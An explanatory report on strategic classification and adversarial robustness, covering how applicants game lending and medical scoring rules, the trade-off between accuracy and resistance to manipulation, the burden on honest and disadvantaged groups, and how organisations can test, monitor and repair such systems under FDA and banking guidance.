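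One of the paper's examples shows how much this can matter. Applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200 (the paper's numbers multiplied by 100), and those with at least 190 are qualified. Acceptance is worth gaming a score up by at most 100 points. If the threshold is public, the best threshold is 200. Everyone whose true score is at least 100 then games their way up to 200, so the decision maker wrongly accepts those between 100 and 190 and is right about only 55% of applicants.

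Suppose instead that applicants know only that the threshold is either 180 or 200, and believe that 180 is 90% likely. Someone with 185 points thinks she already has a 90% chance of acceptance. Reaching 200 would use up 15% of the value of acceptance and raise her chance by only 10 percentage points, so she does nothing. Someone with 195 points would use up only 5% for the same gain, so he games his score up to 200. Only applicants who start with at least 190 points reach 200, so a real threshold of 200 gives the right answer every time.

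This works only because applicants are badly mistaken about which threshold is in use. If they thought the threshold was less than 80% likely to be 180, everyone with at least 100 points would again game their scores up to 200, and accuracy would return to 55%. The decision maker must also know what applicants believe. A lender that relied on this method would profit from a false belief without saying anything false, and the advantage could disappear once rejected applicants compared their scores.

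### Announcing several possible rules

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the decision maker does not need to know applicants' beliefs. The decision maker announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. Applicants are cautious, so they change their features only if they can satisfy every rule in the set.

In an invented example, a loan is worth $2,000 to an applicant, and the lender will judge either her income or her savings. Faking enough income costs $1,500, and faking enough savings costs $1,200. If she knew which one the lender would judge, she would fake it. Because she doesn't know, she would have to fake both to be sure of passing, which would cost $2,700, so she gives up. A stronger applicant who falls short on only one feature can still afford to change it.

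Hikri and Rosenfeld tested the idea on artificial data with two features and simulated applicants.

| Rule | What applicants know | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | The exact rule | 62.9 |
| Anticipates gaming | The exact rule | 88.4 |
| Anticipates gaming | It is one of two rules | 94.5 |
| Anticipates gaming | It is one of three rules | 99.2 |

A single weighted sum of two features can separate good applicants from bad ones only along a straight line. The combinations of features that satisfy three rules at once form an area with corners, and people who can't reach that area stay where they are. The lender still applies one straight line, but people's responses help it separate groups that no straight line could separate otherwise. The three-rule version also burdened qualified applicants less than the public rule that anticipated gaming did.

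However, the 99.2% is weak evidence about real applicants. The researchers drew the true boundary between good and bad cases with three straight lines and removed cases close to it, so three rules suited the data perfectly.

Another experiment used real US employment records, again with simulated responses, and the decision maker announced a range for each weight. When it chose the rule and the ranges together, wider ranges improved accuracy up to a point. But when it fitted a rule for people who knew the exact weights and then hid those weights within ranges, accuracy quickly fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. So a lender shouldn't design a rule for full disclosure and then reveal only ranges.

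Hiding only the threshold has a more limited effect, the same as making gaming harder. The lender in the income example could announce that the threshold is somewhere between $50,000 and $55,000 and actually use $50,000. Someone who earns $48,000 would have to report $55,000 to be sure of passing, which is too large a lie to be worthwhile, so she tells the truth and the lender declines her. An honest applicant who earns $52,000 now gets the loan. But once people discover the real threshold, anyone who earns at least $45,000 can reach it by lying.

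A broker could find out which of three rules is in use just as easily by submitting repeated applications. Two are enough if the broker picks cases on which the rules disagree. The lender could keep switching rules, but it would then make some decisions with the other two, which it included to discourage gaming and not for their accuracy. Switching would also give identical applicants different answers.

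If the lender has to explain a refusal, even one could reveal which rule it chose. A US lender that used the income rule would have to name income in its refusal letter, and an EU lender would have to describe the procedure it had applied. Applicants may also be less cautious than the model assumes. In the $2,000 example, someone who thought the income rule was more than 75% likely would gain on average by faking income alone. Announcing several rules is therefore better suited to a one-off test, such as the job interview in Hikri and Rosenfeld's paper, than to a mortgage.

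### What to disclose and what to withhold

A designer can sort information about the system by who benefits from knowing it. Honest people can use the reasons for a decision to improve or to correct a mistake, but they gain almost nothing from knowing how the software recognises a forged payslip.

| System | Tell people | Withhold | Assume people will find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole classifier that an insurer uses | What photographs to send, and that the insurer checks some claims against laboratory results | How it detects altered images | Which public network the developer started from |
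| Heart-attack score for life insurance | Which features raised the score, and which changes would lower it | Which applicants it will pick for extra tests | The weights and the threshold |
| Mortgage rule | The main reasons, and what change would have led to approval | The signs of forgery, and which files it will audit | The weights and the threshold |

The designer should first reveal reasons that lead people to improve. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have approved his loan if he had owed $6,000 less. That meets the US requirement if debt was a main reason for the refusal, and it follows the EU court's suggestion. Asking his card company for a higher limit might also have changed the result, but telling him so would only teach him to game the rule.

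The lender can't invent a helpful reason, though. If it refused someone because of the type of phone he used, US law requires it to give that as a reason. It can give useful reasons only if it chose useful features. It should also verify any feature for which it gives an exact target. If it tells an applicant that he needed another $300 a month of income but doesn't verify income, a dishonest applicant learns what to write next time.

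The lender should announce that it checks applications, roughly how often, and what happens to people it catches, since a penalty can't deter people who don't know about it. It can keep its checking methods secret. If it refuses a loan because a payslip looks forged and it can't confirm the income, it has to give that reason, but it doesn't have to describe the test that flagged the payslip. The applicant should then have a chance to prove his income another way.

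Everything else should be safe to disclose. To test this before launch, the lender can give a small team a few hundred decisions and refusal letters and ask it to reconstruct the rule, then use it to get unqualified test applications approved. If the team succeeds, the lender should change the features or the checks, because a broker with the same letters could succeed too.

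## Weighing accuracy against resistance, and who bears the cost

If a lender's test team gets unqualified applications approved, the lender can make its approval rule harder to game, but it may misjudge more honest applicants as a result. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often people would have gamed the old rule and on who suffers from each kind of mistake.

### Why resistance can cost accuracy

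A rule that gives less weight to declared income loses information about honest applicants. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the same conflict between accuracy and resistance with an artificial dataset in which each case has one reliable feature and many weak ones.

For a mole classifier, the reliable feature might be an irregular border, which gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time and which a small change to the pixels can't hide. The weak features might be 10,000 measurements of fine texture. Each averages 0.03 for malignant moles and −0.03 for benign ones, but its standard deviation between moles is 1, so it gives the right diagnosis only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels out most of this variation and gives the right diagnosis 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a model that relies mainly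 on texture.

An adversary who lowers every texture measurement of a malignant mole by 0.06 gives it the texture of a benign one. The average is then right about 0.1% of the time, even though each measurement changes far less than it naturally varies.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. In an unaltered photograph, border and texture usually disagree because the border is misleading, which happens in 5% of cases. In an altered one, they usually disagree because the adversary has reversed the texture. The model can't tell these situations apart, so it has to treat them alike. If it trusts the texture in four out of five disagreements, it gets 99% of unaltered photographs right (95% plus four fifths of 5%) but only 19% of altered ones (one fifth of 95%). In general,

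robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

where p is how often the reliable feature is right and δ is the model's error rate on unaltered cases. With p at 95%, a model that is 96% accurate on unaltered photographs can't be more than 76% accurate on altered ones. A model that uses only the border scores 95% on both. Collecting more photographs would not help, because the limit comes from how the features relate to the diagnosis.

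### Whether the loss is unavoidable

The limit applies only if a small change can make a case from one class look just like one from another. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in standard image collections, pictures from different classes differ by more than the changes researchers usually allow. A classifier that is both accurate and resistant should therefore exist, and the paper attributes the loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to find it. This argument is weaker for medicine, where a benign mole and an early melanoma can look alike even to a specialist.

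Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested how much medical models depend on fragile patterns. They altered each training image until a model mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a specialist, the images would look ordinary but mislabelled, because only the fragile patterns matched the labels. A new model trained on these images still got 59% of unaltered tissue images right, compared with 11% for guessing, so the fragile patterns do carry information about the diagnosis.

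Adversarial training, which teaches a model to ignore such patterns, lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points across five kinds of medical image. On tissue images, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. But when the researchers blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the test images, adversarially trained models did better in four of the five tasks. On degraded retinal scans, adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.7% to 60.9%. A hospital whose cameras vary in quality might therefore gain accuracy from it even if nobody attacks the model. The test images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, so these figures may not hold for full-size scans.

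The loss of accuracy is easy to overlook because most papers on resistant models don't give the accuracy of an ordinary model for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives comparison figures for 184 published models that classify everyday pictures. The resistant models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the dataset and the size of the changes they had to resist. Only two beat the ordinary version, each by 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used an ordinary model of a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. A hospital buying a resistant classifier should ask the supplier for the accuracy of the same design without the protection.

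Better training methods can reduce the loss of accuracy that comes with resistance to attack. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested one on two models that recognise places from photographs. The models were right 47% and 55% of the time under attack, and lost less than five points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training did better under attack, but the models lost 14 and 13 points of clean accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) says extra unlabelled data can also ease the conflict between accuracy and resistance. So limited data and methods explain part of the loss, but these results don't show that better ones would eliminate it.

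The loss of accuracy is much smaller on credit data. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on loans from Lending Club, a US lending website. Their attacks changed only what an applicant could plausibly alter, such as income and credit utilisation. Training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked records lowered the AUC on unaltered loans by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

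One of the three models, a neural network, did catch fewer defaults after this training (71.9%, down from 77.3%). In a test set of about 62,600 loans, it missed roughly 670 more defaults but wrongly flagged about 1,900 fewer good borrowers. The AUC hardly changed, so the training seems mostly to have made the network more lenient, and a lender could correct that by moving the threshold.

The resistance the lender would get in return is harder to estimate. Another of the models performed better under attack, with an AUC of 97.9% compared with 90.3% on unaltered loans. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that such attacks changed the records by a fixed amount, which the models learned to recognise. Real applicants exaggerate by different amounts, and some of those who exaggerate repay their loans.

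In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a model loses accuracy because it gives up many weak features that are informative together. A loan application has few such features, which may explain why images and loans differ.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that a model can avoid the conflict by relying on features that cause the outcome. But while conditions stay the same, such a model loses any accuracy the other features would have added, as the lender that ignored education did.

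### The break-even chance of gaming

In the earlier example with two kinds of applicant, the anticipating rule has an error of 0.14 whether or not people game. The naive rule has an error of 0 if nobody games and 0.5 if half of the applicants do. If q is the chance that this gaming happens, the naive rule's expected error is 0.5 × q, and the anticipating rule is better when

0.5 × q > 0.14

which means when q is above 28%. This is the chance that gaming breaks out at all, for instance because brokers work out the rule. It is different from the share of applicants who game, for which the break-even point was about one in seven. The two figures agree, since a 28% chance that half of the applicants will game means that 14% game on average.

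The break-even point is lower if applicants might move their features further than the lender expects. If those who game moved them twice as far, the naive rule's error would be 2.00 and the anticipating rule's 0.49, so the anticipating rule would be better once the chance of gaming exceeded about 8.5%. A lender that can't tell how far applicants would move their features should therefore lean towards the anticipating rule.

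### A heart-attack score with unequal costs

A clinic has to weigh errors by the harm they do, because missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unneeded test. In an invented example, a clinic offers a heart scan to everyone whose risk score is above a threshold, and some patients hide their smoking because a life insurer may see their records. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 will have a heart attack within ten years. The clinic can use an ordinary score, which gives full weight to what patients say about smoking, or a resistant one, which gives it less.

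| | Ordinary score | Resistant score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of future heart attacks flagged) | 80% | 77% |
| Specificity (share of other patients not flagged) | 80% | 79% |
| Sensitivity among patients who hide smoking | 40% | 67% |
| Missed heart attacks if everyone is honest | 200 | 230 |
| Unneeded scans if everyone is honest | 1,800 | 1,890 |

Let an unneeded scan count as 1 and a missed heart attack as 20. If everyone is honest, the ordinary score's mistakes add up to 200 × 20 + 1,800, or 5,800, and the resistant score's to 6,490. If a share g of the patients who will have heart attacks hide their smoking, the totals become

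ordinary: 5,800 + 8,000 × g

resistant: 6,490 + 2,000 × g

The resistant score is better when g is above 11.5%. The calculation leaves out smokers who hide the habit, stay healthy and so avoid an unneeded scan. Including them would raise the break-even point slightly.

The break-even point depends on how much worse a missed heart attack is than an unneeded scan. It is 40% if the two count equally and 10.3% if a missed heart attack counts as 100 unneeded scans. It can't fall below 10%, however serious a heart attack is, because the resistant score also misses 30 more heart attacks among honest patients. A clinic therefore can't justify the resistant score by the seriousness of missed heart attacks alone.

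It could also keep the ordinary score and give every patient a nicotine test. If the test costs a twentieth as much as an unneeded scan and catches everyone who hides smoking, the total is 6,300 whatever patients say. That is always less than the total for the resistant score. It is also less than the total for the ordinary score without the test if more than about 6% of the patients who will have heart attacks hide their smoking.

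### What honest applicants pay

These totals count mistakes but don't show who suffers from them. An insurer that hardens a mole classifier saves money on fraudulent claims, but the extra errors on unaltered photographs fall on honest patients. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures a similar effect called social burden, which is how much money or effort qualified people would need to spend, on average, to get accepted, whether or not they actually spend it.

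In the earlier income example, the lender wants to approve people who earn at least $50,000, and applicants will overstate their income by up to $5,000. Suppose qualified applicants' incomes are spread evenly from $50,000 to $100,000. The table measures the burden in dollars of overstated income.

| Threshold | Unqualified incomes that pass | Qualified applicants who must lie to pass | Average burden on qualified applicants |
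|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $45,000 to $50,000 | None | $0 |
| $52,500 | $47,500 to $50,000 | 5% | $62.50 |
| $55,000 | None | 10% | $250 |

A threshold of $55,000 is the most accurate if everyone games the system, but one in ten qualified applicants must then lie to get a loan, and those who refuse are denied. The middle threshold shuts out half of the unqualified applicants who would otherwise pass and puts a quarter as much burden on qualified applicants.

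Milli and colleagues prove that if people must spend more to look like better risks, any threshold that is more accurate after gaming than the best threshold for honest data also puts a larger burden on qualified people. They recommend choosing a threshold between the two extremes. A lender could also start with the lower threshold and raise it gradually, since applicants need time to learn how to game a new rule.

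The proof covers only gaming, so a higher threshold may still be worth the burden if applicants meet it by paying off debts. A lender can also weigh the burden when fitting the rule. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) does this by adding a term for social effects to the quantity that training minimises.

### Groups that find it harder to adapt

The burden can differ between groups even if raising a credit score by one point costs everyone the same. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold therefore leaves a larger share of creditworthy Black borrowers below it, with more points to gain to reach it. Milli and colleagues had no data on what it costs to raise a score and assumed a fixed cost per point, so their study shows which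 group would lose more but doesn't measure the size of the difference.

A group's scores can be lower for reasons unrelated to repayment. In one of the paper's examples, an employer treats grammatical errors in a job application as a sign of carelessness. A careful non-native speaker makes such errors too, so she looks like a worse candidate than she is.

The gap widens further when the disadvantaged group also faces higher manipulation costs. If it has to spend twice as much as the other group to change a feature, its burden is twice as large at every threshold, so raising the threshold adds more to its burden in absolute terms. If we instead measure fairness by comparing the groups' net gains after everyone responds in the best way, the disadvantaged group still does worse, but the gap doesn't always grow with the threshold.

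*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) shows that a lender's mistakes favour the group that finds gaming easier. Suppose that self-employed applicants can overstate their income by $5,000 and employees by only $1,000, and that applicants in both groups need an income of $50,000 to repay the loan. The right threshold for stated income would be $55,000 for the self-employed and $51,000 for employees. A lender that must use one threshold might choose $53,000. It would then approve self-employed applicants who earn as little as $48,000 and decline employees who earn between $50,000 and $52,000. Any threshold between $51,000 and $55,000 favours the self-employed, and the lender would make more mistakes with one outside that range.

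Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off, even though it might seem fair. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, members of the disadvantaged group are qualified if their feature is at least 30, while members of the advantaged group need at least 40. Without a subsidy, the best threshold is 39.8, which correctly classifies everyone in the disadvantaged group.

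The decision maker then pays 44% of that group's manipulation costs. This makes the groups' ability to game more similar, so the decision maker raises the threshold to 54.6 to screen the advantaged group more strictly without rejecting many people from the other. It now wrongly rejects people in the disadvantaged group who start between 30 and 34.8. Someone in that group who starts at 35 is still accepted, but she spends 99% of what acceptance is worth to her, up from 47%. The advantaged group is also worse off, and only the decision maker gains.

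The researchers built the example to show that this can happen, so it is not evidence of how often it does. The harm comes from the higher threshold, so a lender can avoid it by promising to keep the threshold unchanged when introducing the subsidy. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) describes another approach, which looks for the most accurate rule that keeps the difference in burden between groups below a set limit.

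Hu and colleagues also find cases where both groups and the decision maker would prefer that nobody could game. This supports verifying inputs, which can let a lender keep the lower threshold.

### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build models that resist adversarial examples. They compare the cost of mistakes with and without such a model. If all mistakes cost the same, the resistant model is worthwhile only when

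z < A × p

where z is the accuracy it gives up, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of cases that are attacks. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its cases are attacks, the resistant one may lose at most 0.95 points. At the average losses that Bunzel found, 3.5 to 17.5 points, between 4% and 18% of all cases would have to be attacks.

The formula favors the resistant model by assuming that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, that none fools the resistant one, and that the extra training costs nothing. But it also favors the ordinary model by assuming that a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake. A lender may recover part of a mistaken loan to an honest borrower, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss of accuracy in the 1% example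 rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points.

Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers usually have an easier option than attacking the model. Someone who can alter a hospital's scans could probably alter the written diagnosis instead. Organisations have cheaper defences too. In one of the paper's cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition system and collect $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and issued them with cryptographic keys, without changing the model.

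A random audit shows whether attacks are rare enough for this argument to hold. If a lender thoroughly checks 300 randomly chosen files and finds nothing false, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its files are false.

Some of the sceptics' evidence is weaker. They cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most a third of the time, but attacks that Finlayson and colleagues built on a substitute model left their mole classifier less accurate than guessing. The sceptics also accept that their advice will stop applying eventually, when companies have closed off the easier routes and attacking the model is the easiest one left, so they recommend planning for resistant models in the long term. They already make an exception to their advice for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products.

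### The sceptical case applied to three systems

Sceptics are probably right, for now, that adversarial training isn't worthwhile for a mole classifier that an insurer uses to approve payments. If the training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points, as in Mouton and colleagues' tests, attacks would have to make up more than 2% to 14% of the photographs before it prevented more harm than it caused, assuming that errors on attacked and ordinary photographs are equally harmful. No such attack is publicly known, and the insurer can compare a sample of claims with laboratory reports on the removed tissue.

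The answer could change if the classifier ruled out cancer without a doctor's review, because a single successful attack could kill a patient. Laboratory reports would not reveal the error, since nobody removes a mole that the classifier has labelled benign. The hospital would need signed images and a human check on at least some of the benign results. It should also test an adversarially trained version of the classifier on the hospital's own photographs, since that version might handle poor images better.

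The sceptics' case is strongest for the heart-attack score. It has too few features for invisible changes to work unless it also takes a raw heart trace as input, and even then someone would need a reason to alter the trace. The main risk is a false answer about smoking or selective recording of blood pressure, and the clinic can check both directly.

Mortgage lending fits the sceptics' exception for banks, although their argument about cheaper controls still applies. Once a lender has confirmed an applicant's income with payroll records, it only needs to harden the model against manipulation of the features that remain unverified, which may reduce accuracy very little. Cotality's index flags about 0.78% of US mortgage applications as suspicious. If all of these were attacks, and an error caused by an attack cost the lender as much as any other error, a lender with an 82.3% accurate model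 could give up 0.64 points of accuracy to prevent them. Hardening lowered the accuracy of Niewzwaag and colleagues' logistic regression by 0.3 points from 82.3%.

That comparison combines mortgage fraud with consumer loans, and a flagged application is not always false. Still, the loss is small enough that mixed adversarial training is worth trying as a second layer after income checks. The lender should compare the two models at the same approval rate, so that a more lenient threshold isn't mistaken for an effect of the training. It should also test both models on real falsified applications from its own files, because a model that has only learned to recognise a simulated attack would fail that test.

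## Approving, monitoring and repairing the system

Someone has to decide whether the finished system is ready for real patients or borrowers. This might be the chief risk officer in a bank or a senior doctor in a hospital. Approvers rarely have time to study the model itself, but they can ask the designer for evidence and decide, before seeing it, which results would stop the release.

### What to ask for before release

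| Evidence | What it should contain | Refuse release if |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Everyone who gains from a wrong answer, and what stops each of them | Someone has a strong motive and an easy method, and nothing stops them |
| Accuracy on unaltered cases | Both error rates, for each site and each large group | The model does worse than the current process, overall or at a large site |
| Accuracy on manipulated cases | Results from several attacks, including some the designer did not train against | The expected harm from errors is greater than under the current process |
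| Paid gaming test | What the testers spent, what they tried and how often it worked | Someone in the threat model could profit by copying them |
| Fallback process | Staffing, and the results of a rehearsal | Nobody has rehearsed it at a realistic volume |

The threat model should state its assumptions. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter data passing through it. A mole classifier that accepts unsigned images would fail under that assumption.

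The approver should also confirm that the designer tested the version that will go into use. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain any differences between the tested version and the one they will market. It also asks them to keep the test data hidden from the model's developers, who might otherwise adjust the model to fit that data.

The FDA holds that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past data, so it tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness. A lender can use an audit to get the likelihood it needs for a break-even calculation, but a hospital has no comparable record of people altering scans to hide cancers. If a classifier rules out cancer without a doctor's review, the approver should refuse to release it whenever testers find a practical way to hide a cancer from it, even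 if nobody is known to have tried that method.

### Paying people to game the system

A gaming test should cover the whole lending process, including the loan officers and document checks, because a false application has to get past all of them. The testers should know what a broker would know and have as much money to spend as a real adversary might. The lender should pay them for each success so that they keep trying when their first idea fails.

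In an invented example, testers spend $15,000 working out a lender's mortgage rule and then submit 40 false applications, which cost $200 each. The lender approves 12 (30%) and traces three (7.5%) back to the sender. As in the threat model, the average gain from one more attempt is the chance of approval times the value of an approval, minus the cost of the attempt and the expected loss from getting caught.

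| Who copies the testers | Value of approval | Loss if caught | Average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed broker | $4,000 | $100,000 | −$6,500 |
| Ordinary borrower | $20,000 | $50,000 | $2,050 |
| Fraudster with a stolen identity | $300,000 | $0 | $89,800 |

The lender has deterred the broker but not the other two. An ordinary borrower would not spend $15,000 on research, but he could buy advice from someone who had done so. The approver should refuse to release the system until the lender improves its income and identity checks.

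Even if all 40 applications had failed, the true success rate could still be about 7%, which would be worth $21,000 per attempt to the fraudster on average. The testers would need roughly 4,500 failures in a row to show that his $200 attempts lose money. When one success is worth so much, the lender needs a safeguard it can inspect directly, such as meeting the borrower in person.

A report on a gaming test can include the same items the FDA lists for a report on a simulated break-in: the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. The approver should read the testers' original report, along with the designer's reasons for leaving any weakness unfixed. The FDA warns that weaknesses a tester can exploit will probably become easier to exploit as the product ages, and recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals, such as every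 year.

### A fallback that can handle the volume

If the model fails, people usually have to make the decisions. A lender with 10,000 applications a year receives about 40 each working day. If a full review takes two hours, four reviewers can finish 15 a day, and the backlog grows by 25 a day. From about the thirteenth working day, new applications would miss the 30-day US deadline for a decision. The lender could train more reviewers or keep in reserve a simpler scoring rule that uses only verified features.

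The fallback should not depend on information that people have learned to fake. A reviewer who reads the same forged payslips may do no better than the model. A clinic could fall back on a heart-attack score that leaves out what patients say about smoking, and an insurer could ask a dermatologist to examine the mole in person.

### Counting applicants near the threshold

A lender can measure the spike and dip that gaming leaves around a threshold. Suppose it approves applicants who score at least 620. It counts one quarter's applications in five-point score bands and compares them with the numbers it would expect based on the year before the rule.

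| Score | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605–609 | 196 | 190 | −6 |
| 610–614 | 204 | 158 | −46 |
| 615–619 | 212 | 104 | −108 |
| 620–624 | 220 | 341 | +121 |
| 625–629 | 228 | 263 | +35 |
| 630–634 | 236 | 239 | +3 |

A count of about 220 typically varies by around 15 (its square root), so an excess of 121 is very unlikely to be chance. The two bands just below the threshold are short by 154 applicants, and the two just above have 156 extra. Roughly 155 people therefore seem to have moved above the threshold, about a quarter of the 604 who scored between 620 and 629.

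The counts don't show who moved or whether they lied. To find out, the lender could check 100 files from that range against payroll records, and another 100 with scores well above it. If 20 incomes in the first group are false and only two in the second, applicants or brokers are probably gaming the rule. If the incomes are true but many applicants have recently paid off debts, the threshold has encouraged them to improve their finances. Some bunching is also an ordinary response to prices. Many US borrowers choose a deposit that brings their loan to exactly 80% of the property's value, because lenders usually require mortgage insurance above that level.

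Altered images can make a model very confident in a wrong answer, so an insurer should look for too many extreme scores as well as too many borderline ones.

### Drifting features, repeat attempts and unusual brokers

A lender should also track each feature against an independent measure of the same fact. If average declared income rises by 9% in a year but average income in a random sample that the lender verifies rises by 3%, applicants are probably exaggerating more than before.

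Repeated applications can also reveal gaming, especially if the lender links them by person and by loan officer. Honest corrections to income should go both up and down. If 170 of 200 corrections raise the applicant's income, someone should look at the files. The pattern may be innocent, because applicants who have just been refused have good reason to look for income they forgot to mention.

Comparisons between brokers need more care. Suppose that 200 honest brokers each submit 50 applications a year, and that one application in ten normally lands just above the threshold. The average broker has five of these, but by chance alone about two of the 200 brokers will have 11 or more. A lender that dropped every broker with more than double the average would therefore drop honest ones. It should check a sample of those brokers' files and see whether the pattern continues the next year, because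 an honest broker has only about one chance in 11,000 of reaching 11 two years running.

Clinics' scores can also differ for legitimate reasons. A skin cancer centre will submit more suspicious moles than a family doctor does. If laboratory tests confirm cancer in the usual share of the moles the centre removes, its high scores are probably genuine.

### Why late outcomes hide gaming

The clearest sign of gaming is that people with good scores have bad outcomes, but this can take years to appear. Suppose a lender makes 6,000 loans a year and 3% eventually default. Applicants then learn to game the rule, and a tenth of new loans go to people whose default rate is 9%. The overall default rate rises to 3.6%.

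If a tenth of all defaults happen in the first year, the lender will see about 22 that year when it expected 18. Chance could easily explain that difference. Once all the defaults have appeared, there will be 216 instead of 180, which is fairly strong evidence, but by then the lender may have made several more years of bad loans. Rising house prices can delay the signal further.

Missed first payments appear within weeks, so they help catch borrowers who never meant to repay. They are less useful for catching someone who exaggerated his income by 10% and can afford the loan until he has an unexpected bill. The best early evidence therefore comes from checking a random sample of files each month, which shows within days whether the inputs are true.

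### Gaming, improvement or different applicants

Scores can rise for honest reasons, and defaults can rise without any gaming. The next table gives the usual pattern for each explanation.

| Explanation | Features that are hard to change | Stated figures and independent records | Defaults among people with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Stay the same | Move apart | Rise, mostly near the threshold |
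| Improvement | Stay the same | Agree | Stay about the same |
| Different applicants | Change | Agree | Usually stay about the same |
| Weaker economy | Stay the same | Agree | Rise at most scores |

Applicants can game a credit score without falsifying any records, for example by getting a higher card limit. The lender can catch this by checking whether related facts changed too. If credit utilisation falls across many applicants while the amounts they owe stay the same, their finances probably haven't improved, even though their scores have.

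A rise in defaults can have more than one cause at once. A recession may lead more people to overstate their incomes and also make honest borrowers default. The lender can separate the two effects by comparing default rates among borrowers whose income it verified with those among similar borrowers whose income it did not. The rise among verified borrowers shows the effect of the economy, and any additional rise among unverified borrowers is probably due to false income figures.

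### Retraining, withdrawing a feature or stopping the model

Retraining is the right response when the inputs are still accurate but the applicants or the economy have changed. If people are gaming a feature, ordinary retraining can make its weight swing up and down, so the lender should verify the feature or withdraw it. Withdrawing a feature changes everyone's score, so for each easily faked feature, the designer should prepare and test a version of the model that omits it and has its own threshold before release.

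The approver should agree on the trigger for action in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep lending. Suppose a lender can tolerate false incomes in 2% of files and checks 200 files a month. At that rate, it would expect to find four false incomes a month. If it acts when it finds nine or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in 50. If the true rate rises to 6%, it has about an 85% chance of noticing in any one month.

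The organisation should return to manual review when it can't tell which decisions are affected, or when an error could do permanent harm. It should name the person who can switch the model off and make sure someone with that power is always available. After switching the model off, that person should save the logs and a copy of the model before anyone repairs it, block the method the adversary used, and work out which past decisions to reopen. These include refusals as well as approvals, since an adversary or a hasty repair may have caused the system to refuse loans to honest applicants.

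A hospital usually can't repair a classifier it bought, and the manufacturer may need the FDA's permission to change it. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved in advance. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers. Before buying a classifier, a hospital should ask whether the plan covers retraining after an attack.

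### US rules for medical devices

The 2025 NIST guide to adversarial machine learning is voluntary. It gives reviewers a common vocabulary and a list of attacks to compare with their threat model, but it sets no pass mark and focuses more on attacks on models than on applicants who exaggerate.

The FDA has more power. US law requires manufacturers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for handling security weaknesses, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. Most of the detail in the FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance is advice, and manufacturers may meet the law in other ways. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy for devices under attack. It deals with safety and effectiveness rather than financial losses, so an insurer that loses money because clinics photograph the wrong mole has to protect itself.

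In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to test how a model handles foreseeable changes in its inputs, and to report results by clinic and type of equipment. The draft's cybersecurity section lists data poisoning and evasion among the risks to address, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The FDA plans to finalise the draft in the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

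Manufacturers can't safely wait for the final version. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some whose only connection is a USB port. The FDA is at an earlier stage with devices based on generative AI, such as one that writes its own summary of a scan. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor these devices.

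### US guidance for banks

In April 2026 the three federal banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), recommends testing models on data from a later period, having independent experts challenge them, and comparing predictions with outcomes. It also recommends that banks validate the models they buy. These steps would help a bank notice gaming, but the guidance doesn't discuss people who manipulate a model's inputs.

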